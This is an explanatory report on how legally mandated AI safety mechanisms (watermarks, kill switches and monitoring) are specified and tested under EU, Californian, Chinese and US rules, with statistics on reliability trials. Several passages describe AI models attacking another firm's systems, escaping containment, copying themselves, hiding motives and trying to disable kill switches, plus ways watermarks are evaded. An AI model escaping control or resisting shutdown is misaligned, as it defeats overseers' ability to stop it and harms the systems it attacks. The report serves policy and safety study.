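# Testing standards for legally required AI safety mechanisms: watermarks, kill switches and monitoring

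## Mandates, standards and tests

Laws have long required manufacturers to build safety devices into ordinary products, such as childproof caps on medicine bottles. Legislators now want to do something similar with artificial intelligence. A mandated safety mechanism is a technical safeguard that a law or binding rule requires a company to build in or operate. For AI, the main candidates are watermarks that identify AI-generated content, kill switches that stop a system, and monitoring that detects dangerous behaviour. Unlike the bottle cap, none of these has been in ordinary use for decades, so people who draft, oppose or must obey such laws disagree about whether a mechanism should have to pass a standard test before the law requires it. Most of the terms they use come from engineering and product safety.

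### The three mechanisms

A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated text, images, audio or video that a matching detector can find. When a language model writes text, it usually has several acceptable next words and picks among them partly at random. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) describes how a developer can use a secret scheme to bias these choices, so that certain words appear slightly more often than they otherwise would, without readers noticing. A detector that has the scheme counts the favoured words and calculates how likely that count would be by chance. The less likely it is, the stronger the evidence that the model wrote the text. The detector recognises only its own developer's watermark, so a negative result does not rule out another company's model. Signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to the file, serves a similar purpose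 without changing the content.

A kill switch is the technical means and procedure for quickly stopping an AI system, cutting access to it or restricting it. Refineries and chemical plants have for years had equivalent systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes possible interventions at every level from the physical infrastructure up to the software through which a model acts. At each level the action can be narrow or broad. An operator can block one network address or many, and can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, but broader actions cause more collateral disruption. The party that controls a given switch may not be the company that built the model.

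Monitoring means continuously recording and checking what an AI system does, so that people notice dangerous behaviour and act on it. Often, software raises an alert and a person decides whether to act on it. Goryachev (2026) reports in the blog post *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that OpenAI described such an arrangement to 31 members of Congress in September 2026. OpenAI's researchers and security engineers had 30 minutes to check whether an alert was legitimate, and the company was working toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

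### Mandates and standards

A mandate is a legal duty. For example, an act of Congress has required child-resistant packaging for liquid nicotine sold in the United States since July 2016.

A technical standard is a written set of definitions, requirements or test methods for common and repeated use. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for US federal agencies, defines the term broadly in *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, including terminology, dimensions and sampling procedures. A standard is not binding by itself, and its force depends on how a legislature or regulator uses it.

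Companies may follow or ignore a voluntary standard. Many such standards come from private bodies that bring interested parties together. OMB uses the term "voluntary consensus standard" only for those developed through an open and balanced process, with due process, a route of appeal, and general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. An example is the specification for full-size baby cribs from the standards organisation ASTM, which manufacturers, test laboratories, consumer advocates and regulators developed together.

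According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, a harmonised standard is developed by one of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) at the Commission's request, and manufacturers can use it to show that they comply with EU law. Using the standard is voluntary, so a lift maker, for example, may satisfy the law with another technical solution. The advantage of using it is that, once the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume at the outset that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, warns that even a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect.

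A mandatory standard is one required by law. The crib specification became mandatory in 2010, when the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) wrote a modified version into federal regulation. Every manufacturer and importer of full-size cribs then had to meet it.

Standards also differ in what they prescribe. A design standard prescribes the device or technique itself, while a performance standard states the required result and how to measure it, and leaves the design open. The classic example of a performance standard is the one for child-resistant caps. According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85% of the children in a test must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten. At least 90% of the adults must open it within five minutes. Any cap that meets these thresholds is acceptable, and the regulation, reproduced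 in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, forbids the CPSC to prescribe specific packaging designs.

One document can contain both design and performance standards. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2026) summarises the 2025 revision of the crib specification, which requires cribs with mesh sides to have a rigid barrier that rises at least five inches above the mattress support. This is effectively a design rule, though CPSC lists it among the performance requirements. The same revision limits the gap between mesh and barrier to one inch when a tester pulls the mesh outward with 20 pounds of force, and lets the maker decide how to achieve this. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible. For a kill switch, a design standard might require a physical cut-off in every data centre, while a performance standard might require all copies of a model to stop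 within a stated number of seconds under a stated test.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets a standard. It ranges from a maker's own declaration to testing, inspection and certification by an outside body. The requirements for bottle caps are light. The company that fills the package issues the certificate, anyone who follows the official protocol may run the test, and CPSC does not approve packages in advance.

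### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a product meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it does the job in real use. A product can meet its specification and still not do the job. NASA's systems engineering handbook expresses the distinction as two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Verification tests normally take place in a controlled environment, where engineers compare measurements with a list of requirements. In validation tests, typical users operate the product in realistic or simulated conditions, and evaluators judge whether it is effective.

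Bottle caps again show that a product can meet its specification and still fail in use because the specification is flawed. When CPSC (1995) revised the tests for child-resistant packaging, it acknowledged that the original requirements were written before such packaging was widely used, and so without the benefit of experience. Caps could pass the official test and still be so awkward that some adults avoided them or did not use them properly, which left children unprotected. The revision replaced the existing adult panel with 100 people aged 50 to 70. EPA, the environmental regulator, adopted the change for pesticides and expected that more people would buy the packages and use them properly if they were easier to open.

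The same thing can happen with a kill switch. Suppose an AI company installs a stop button to satisfy a law. The specification requires every copy of the model on the company's servers to halt within ten seconds of an authorised employee pressing the button. Engineers start a thousand copies and press the button, and all of them halt in six seconds. The button passes verification, and would pass again if an outside laboratory repeated the test.

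Suppose the model had been working as an agent, carrying out a task on its own through software tools. An hour earlier, it had used a leaked password to log in to a machine at another firm and had started a program there. The button halts the model, but the program keeps running. If it is a simple script, it goes on copying files or trying passwords until it finishes. If it can call another company's model, or a stolen copy of the original, the agent may carry on much as before. The button meets its specification but fails validation because the harm continues. Making it faster would not help, because the specification covers only the company's own servers.

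A test for this failure would have to start processes outside the company and check whether they also stop. It would probably have to involve other companies. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require both broader switches and more coordination. They also want whoever orders a shutdown to decide in advance how to evaluate and verify it.

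Something close to this has already happened. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece arguing for a kill switch law, adds that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. This is an advocate's account, but it points to a second gap in the ten-second specification. The engineers' test starts timing when somebody presses the button, so it leaves out the time needed to notice that the agent has escaped, plus perhaps half an hour to check the alert. That delay can be far longer than ten seconds.

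### Reliability, robustness and error rates

Reliability is how often a mechanism works correctly under normal conditions, and robustness is how well it keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to defeat it. A text watermark might be highly reliable on essays copied straight from a chatbot but fragile once people paraphrase the essay or translate it into another language and back, which Srinivasan lists among the common ways to evade detection. With a kill switch, the adversary may be the AI system it is meant to stop. Semafor reports that AI models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and trying to disable the switch.

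Two further terms apply to watermark detectors, monitoring systems and anything else that has to tell one kind of case from another. The detection rate is the share of true cases that the detector finds. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Neither figure means much alone, since a monitor that raised an alert at every action would have a perfect detection rate but be useless. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false positive rate is good enough for uses such as education. At that rate, a university that checked 5,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 50 students. Working out how many trials are needed to establish such a rate with confidence is a separate statistical problem.

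A performance standard has to specify how much failure is acceptable. The cap standard explicitly allows up to 15% of the tested children to open the package in the first five minutes, and the legal definition of special packaging expressly does not require that the package keep out every young child.

### Four orders of mandate and test

Lawmakers can sequence the mandate and the test in four ways. A test here means a standard method that outsiders can repeat, with a defined passing result. The sequences differ only in timing, so an early test can still be a bad one.

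In the first order, *test then mandate*, the test method exists and manufacturers can build to it before the duty binds anyone. Crib rules followed this order in 2010, and US law now makes it almost automatic for them. When ASTM revises its crib specification, the new version becomes binding 180 days after ASTM notifies CPSC, or on a later date CPSC sets, unless CPSC finds within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. ASTM gave notice of the latest revision on February 2, 2026, and CPSC set August 1 as the effective date, subject to withdrawal if it received a significant objection. CPSC's earlier request for comments drew eight replies, seven of them from students doing a class assignment.

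The second order is *mandate with the test method in the same rule*. The regulation on child-resistant packaging lists the substances that need it, from aspirin to turpentine, and sets out the test protocol. Before adding a substance, CPSC must find that suitable packaging is technically feasible. It takes this to include technology that "can be developed", so the rule can require packaging somewhat beyond what is on the market. A legal requirement that lawmakers deliberately set beyond what existing technology can do is called a technology-forcing rule. Companies then normally have between 180 days and a year to comply. The risk, which came to light in 1995, is that regulators write the test with little experience of the device in use.

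In the third order, *mandate first and test method later*, the legislature enacts the duty and leaves the technical detail to others. The leading example is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which places obligations on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, and relies on harmonised standards to specify how to meet them. By October 2025, drafting was so late that the standards bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

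The first of them, on quality management, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It became applicable on October 14, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Meanwhile, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27 had postponed the high-risk obligations themselves (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The standard covers how a company organises and documents its work, so a provider could follow it fully without learning how often a particular safeguard fails.

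The fourth order is *mandate with no test*, as when a by-law requires every shop to keep a fire extinguisher but doesn't specify its size, its type or how often anyone should inspect it. Semafor summarises the American kill switch bill as a duty to maintain the ability to shut models down at short notice. If a legislature enacted only those words, companies would have to decide for themselves what counts as shut down and how short the notice should be, and a regulator or court would probably consider these questions only after a switch had failed.

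## What AI laws and bills require, and which tests they attach

The European Union, California and China now require marks on AI-generated content. But duties to build in a kill switch or to monitor an AI system are mostly not yet in force, because the EU has postponed its own and the American ones are still bills and recommendations. These laws and proposals also differ in what a company has to prove and to whom. In several cases, a company could not tell from the text alone whether its product complied.

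### Marks on AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may also weigh the limits of each type of content, the cost, and what experts generally accept as the best current technique, which technical standards can help identify. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market by then until December 2, a grace period that has just ended.

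The qualifiers matter as much as the adjectives. Suppose an image generator's watermark survives cropping but disappears when someone photographs the screen. A regulator objects that the mark is not robust, and the provider answers that no known watermark does better at a bearable cost. To settle this, someone has to apply the provider's watermark and the best competing one to the same images, alter them in the same ways, and compare how often each detector still finds the mark. Without an agreed method for this test, the regulator will struggle to show a breach and the provider to show compliance.

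No agreed method existed when the duty began. The European Commission had published a code of practice for providers less than eight weeks earlier, on June 10, but its notice *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues write in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code therefore carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity.

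Much of the Code is a design standard. Signatories must apply both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to audio, images, video and text inside files such as PDFs, because the drafters judged that no single technique yet meets all four requirements. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which is required for text longer than 200 tokens (the fragments in which language models process text), or roughly 150 English words. The drafters accept that the watermark may work less well at this length than in very long passages. Because a weak detector can mislead people, a company may restrict its text detector to verified experts such as journalists, regulators and researchers.

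The Code also allows for a performance standard, under which a company may in future use a different technique, even a single one, if it proves on recognised evaluation methods and benchmarks that the result is at least as good. Until those methods emerge, signatories may show compliance through documented internal tests, which market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce product rules) can review.

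Under Measure 4.2, signatories test their marking and detection before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. Until recognised methods appear, in particular any that the Commission's AI Office endorses, they report the results against internal benchmarks and industry best practice. They can choose to bring in independent experts or test under a regulator's supervision.

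The tests must cover normal conditions, ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, and signatories must demonstrate low error rates. The Code gives no figure for "low", and it explicitly sets no quantitative metric for effectiveness, meaning that people can access and understand the detection result. It also doesn't specify how severe the alterations should be. If two companies each reported a 2% detector error rate, one after light image compression and the other after heavy compression, a regulator would learn little from comparing the figures.

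Outsiders may be able to fill some of the gap by building a common benchmark, since signatories must give independent researchers, regulators and several other groups free access to their detectors with no limit on the number of requests. Signatories also have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detection service or a public signpost in the content showing which detector to use. The test method for Article 50(2) has yet to be set, so for now companies use their own tests.

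California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the output that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. The disclosure must follow widely accepted industry standards and, as far as technically feasible, be permanent or extraordinarily hard to remove.

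The Act does not name the standards or set out a test of how easily the disclosure can be removed. The closest it comes is requiring that the provider's own free detection tool can find the disclosure. The company that makes the mark therefore also makes the tool that checks for it, and a tool that finds the mark in an unedited file would seem to satisfy that clause even if a minute of editing makes the mark undetectable. The state's attorney general could still argue that the mark was too easy to remove, but would have to find a standard for that from outside the Act.

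China issued its labelling measures in March 2025 together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, and both took effect on September 1, 2025. Providers must attach a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The standard prescribes the form of the labels in detail. For example, the text on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side. Online platforms must check for the metadata and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

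An inspector can check China's labeling requirements with a ruler and a program that reads file metadata, so providers can tell whether they comply. But the inspector can confirm only that the label is present. Metadata does not survive a screenshot, and the measures only encourage providers to add watermarks, which might survive one. China's rule therefore has the clearest test of the three and probably the least demanding.

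The U.S. Congress also has a labelling bill, the *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, which Senators Schatz, Curtis and Warner introduced on June 24, 2026. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day.

### Logs and stop buttons in Europe

The EU AI Act also requires versions of kill switches and monitoring for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, including, where appropriate, through a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how a system performs after it reaches the market.

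These duties depend on what a system is used for, not on how powerful its underlying model is. They cover a tool that ranks job applicants, and the stop function lets a recruiter halt it. A chatbot built on a far more capable model may not be high-risk. Article 14 is therefore a poor match for the American kill switch bills, whose sponsors want to be able to stop the most powerful models altogether.

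The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, for stand-alone systems such as the recruiting tool, and a year later for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. The amending regulation of July 2026 moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. In practice, this also delays the monitoring duty in Article 72, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

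Late standards were a large part of the reason. Under the Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, the duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance aids were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the member states dropped that condition and kept the dates. Companies gained certainty about the timetable, but the duties will now start whether or not the standards are ready.

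The EU delayed a mandate it had already enacted to allow time for the testing method to be developed. None of the three articles sets a figure, such as how quickly a stop button must work or what share of harmful events the logs must capture, so any test will have to come from the standards. Providers of most stand-alone systems will carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

### Shutdown bills in Congress

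The most detailed American proposal is U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at market prices. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

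The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to impose the duty by rule within 90 days of enactment and publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180 days. If it did each at the deadline, then for about three months companies might have to maintain a capability that no official document described in any detail, unless the rule itself did so or gave them time to comply. Companies could lawfully ignore the standards once they were published. The department would renew the rule every year and could add a test then, but the bill would not require it to.

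The bill provides for one check, after a serious incident. The department could then order a company to act, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, save the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its records, and confirm that it had done so. The department would verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. The first mandatory check of a kill switch would therefore come during an emergency. The department could use its subpoena and investigation powers earlier, for example to demand records of drills, but the bill would not require companies to hold drills.

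One clause may even discourage companies from testing their switches. A company that corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the law. Companies can therefore test their switches and fix any faults within that time without fear of a penalty, but one that never tests is unlikely to discover a defect until an order arrives. The fines are otherwise heavy, at up to $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. A careful company would probably test anyway, though its incentive depends on how likely it thinks an order is.

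The definition of an incident leaves a second gap. It covers a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". A company would therefore not have to report a model that resisted shutdown in a laboratory trial. This protects companies that test honestly, but the government would not automatically receive the most useful evidence about whether kill switches work.

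It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach that prompted it. The Hugging Face attack began inside an evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A lawyer could argue that the evaluation stopped being a test once the model was attacking another firm's computers, and the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment, supports this reading. It is harder to argue that the bill covers an unreleased model, because a company becomes subject to the law by selling access to a system and earning revenue from it.

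Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged in remarks published by his office that the bill as written would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends on January 3, when unpassed bills lapse. The bill has some Republican sympathy beyond Moran's. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, backed a kill switch requirement at an event with Lieu on October 8.

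The AI Emergency Button Act is a simpler measure that would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, according to its Senate sponsor, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy. Companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16 Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee first study the risks and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying another study could delay action further.

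Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on September 24, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. As Kennedy describes it, the Senate bill sets a mandate but no test. Paul's question also shows that a vague duty leaves both its scope and its standard of success unclear. The Kill Switch Act limits its scope with cost and revenue thresholds, which would exclude most medical software companies but not a large developer whose model a hospital uses. It also requires the department to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

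### Finding rogue agents and auditing developers

The two kill switch bills place the duty on the company that offers the model. A third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, concerns the organisations whose networks AI agents operate in. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the bill, which Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported on September 3. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, a year to write standards, guidelines and best practices for AI agents.

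*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes a bill under which organisations would learn how to keep a running inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, and monitor agents in real time for data theft or behaviour outside their approved limits. They would also learn how to revoke an agent's access at any time, which amounts to a local kill switch.

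Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. For everyone else the standards would be guidance. This bill comes closest of the American bills to *test then mandate*, because a company could read the NIST documents before a government contract bound it. It is less certain that there would be a test, since a guideline can call for detecting agents that exceed their limits without stating what share of them a detector must find or how many false alarms are tolerable. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security or internet infrastructure and may hope to sell the tools for these safeguards.

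The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and ITPro reports that 79% of organisations had no tested capability to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells data security products, so it benefits from the finding, but its survey did ask about tested capability, which the Kill Switch Act does not require.

Sources differ on whether and when the bill was formally introduced. Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on September 9, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. ITPro dates the introduction to September 15.

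Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in July. The bill would require large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it does not prescribe a kill switch. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An outside auditor would check every year that the developer follows its framework. The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization to assess whether their monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

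Under the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A laboratory cannot measure this with a simple count. The bill leaves most of the work of making it measurable to the verifiers, who must propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods when they apply for a licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would decide whether each plan was good enough, and could revoke a licence if advances in technology made the methods obsolete. Two verifiers might therefore test the same kind of monitoring system differently, although the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for all assessments.

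Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks and verifiers, and developers' frameworks would be due a year after enactment at the earliest. Developers would then have about six months to adapt if the department meets its deadline. A kill switch would be examined only where a developer relied on one as a safeguard. The act would impose its mandate before the test method is set, and there may be several methods.

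The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act are hard to reconcile. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on fresh findings. The summary says this would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Yet the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns in incidents that could easily involve the same risk. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, it would have to specify which department gives the order.

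The federal government already has one testing scheme for advanced models, which measures their capabilities. Under an executive order of June 2, companies may volunteer their models for benchmarking of advanced hacking abilities and give the government access up to 30 days before wider release. These tests might show that a model is dangerous enough to need a kill switch, but not whether the switch works.

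### California's proposals

Governor Gavin Newsom has gone further than Congress in asking for proof. In September 2026, he issued Executive Order N-9-26, which convened four experts and told state agencies to speed up two new laws, SB 813 on independent verification organizations and AB 1405 on a registry of AI auditors. He published the experts' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18.

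CalMatters reports that the panel wants developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. State officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Random Lengths News, summarising the governor's announcement, reports that developers would have to develop "verified" containment protocols. The state would set baseline standards, drawing on national and international ones, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The panel also wants to cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

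Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to maintain a kill switch but could comply for years without using it. The California proposal would require the company to show somebody that the switch has an effect. How much it would have to show depends on standards that do not exist yet. An auditor might accept a repeat of the ten-second button test, which did not detect the program running at another firm. The legislature could write the test method into the same law, as with the bottle cap rules, or require a demonstration and leave the details to an agency, as the EU does.

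These recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". On September 23, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered safeguards for the state's own AI purchases, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems.

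As introduced, the federal FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. That list does not clearly cover a shutdown duty but might cover independent checks of one, so California could end up able to require a kill switch but not outside tests of it. Trahan's office issued a revised summary on November 19 under which stricter state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast found a week later that no new bill text had followed.

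The table gives the position on December 5, 2026.

| Instrument | Duty | Status | Test, and who runs it | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), with the Code of Practice | Machine-readable marks on AI output | In force since August 2, 2026; Code voluntary | Internal benchmarks, run by the provider | Mandate first, method later |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 72 | Logs, stop function, monitoring after sale | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Awaits standards; mostly the provider | Mandate first, method later; start delayed |
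| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden disclosure in images, video and audio | In force since August 2, 2026 | None, beyond the provider's own detection tool | Mandate with no test |
| China's labelling measures | Visible or audible label, and metadata | In force since September 1, 2025 | Check against a national standard for the label's form | Mandate with method in the same package |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ability to stop, restrict or shut down a model | House committee | Homeland Security audit, after an order only | Mandate first, voluntary standards later |
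| AI Emergency Button Act | Kill switch in advanced models | Fast track blocked in Senate; House bill introduced | None in the sponsor's description | Mandate with no test |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Finding, monitoring and revoking agents, for federal agencies and contractors | House bill | NIST to write standards; tester not specified | Standard, then mandate |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Risk framework, monitoring and safeguards | House bill; revision announced | Annual outside audit; verifiers propose methods | Mandate first, method later |
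| California panel's proposals | Demonstrated ability to shut models down | Recommendation | Independent testing to state standards | Depends on the bill |

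## What a test can show about reliability and robustness

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must show that their watermark detectors have "low" error rates, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not limit how often a switch may fail. Someone will eventually have to set numbers for both. Some limits on what a test can show come from probability theory and are the same for a bottle cap, a stop button and a monitoring program. Others arise because an opponent, possibly the AI system itself, may be trying to defeat the mechanism.

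### Counting clean trials

A stop button that works 20 times in a row in testing may still fail later. A button that fails one time in ten would work on all 20 presses about 12% of the time.

A better question is how bad the button could be and still have a reasonable chance of producing this record. Let p be the true probability of failure on one press. The probability of success is then 1 − p, and if the presses are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at outcomes with a probability of 5%. The largest failure rate still compatible with the clean record then follows in three steps:

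(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

For 20 presses the rule gives 15%. The exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports the same figure for an evaluator that gave no false positives on 20 components. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate anything under 20%, so the evaluator passed, but they did not claim that it never gives false positives.

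The formula also gives the number of trials needed for a chosen limit on the failure rate. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, 29 trials without a failure show a rate below 10%, 299 show a rate below 1%, and 2,995 show a rate below 0.1%. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials.

"95% confidence" means that a button that fails exactly 1% of the time would work on all 299 presses, and so pass the test, only one time in twenty, not that the button has a 95% chance of being good enough.

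A good button can also fail the test. A button that fails once in a thousand presses is ten times better than the 1% limit, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 presses. To have a 95% chance of passing, a button can fail no more than about once in 5,800 presses. A regulator who finds this too harsh can allow one failure in 473 presses instead, which gives the same protection against bad buttons.

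A test also shows less if a company can retake it after failing. A button that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The rules therefore have to require companies to report every attempt and what they changed between attempts.

Measuring a failure rate takes more data than setting an upper limit on it. Researchers in speaker recognition (identifying people by voice) use a rule of thumb that *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) calls Doddington's Rule of 30, which says an estimate needs at least 30 observed errors. For a system that errs 1% of the time, this means about 3,000 trials.

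Comparing two systems is harder still. If one system fails 1% of the time and another fails half as often, Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,679 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This matters for the EU Code, which lets a company replace the prescribed marking techniques with another if it shows that the replacement is at least as good.

Some reliability claims would take more testing than is practical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a claim of one failure in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. Mathematical proof can reduce the number of runs needed. If engineers can prove that a program behaves correctly in all but 1% of cases, they need to sample only from that 1%, and 30 million runs are enough. Nobody can produce such a proof for the behaviour of a large language model. Bengio, Clare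 and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds.

Current safety tests for AI models fall well short of such numbers. Kaur looked at eight widely used sets of test questions, and the largest has 2,100. AdvBench, a well-known set, has 520. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of AdvBench's questions has a harm rate below 0.57%, or one in 174. That is useful for ruling out common harms, but a model with a true rate of one in a thousand would also get a perfect score 59% of the time.

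### What counts as one trial

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, and testers can easily count too many. The ten-second stop button halted a thousand copies of a model at one press. If one signal travels to all the copies through the same piece of software, they will nearly always halt together or keep running together, so the press is much closer to one trial than to a thousand. In that case, the test does not support the failure rate below 0.3% that a thousand independent successes would.

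Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. If a thousand trials form one group and ρ is 1, they count as a single trial. Kaur gives the example of a set of test questions in groups of 25, each group built from one template. Here ρ is only 0.1, yet the set carries about as much information as a set of independent questions 29% of its size.

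Published results can leave the rate of bad responses unclear. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, listed four bad results among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them. Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

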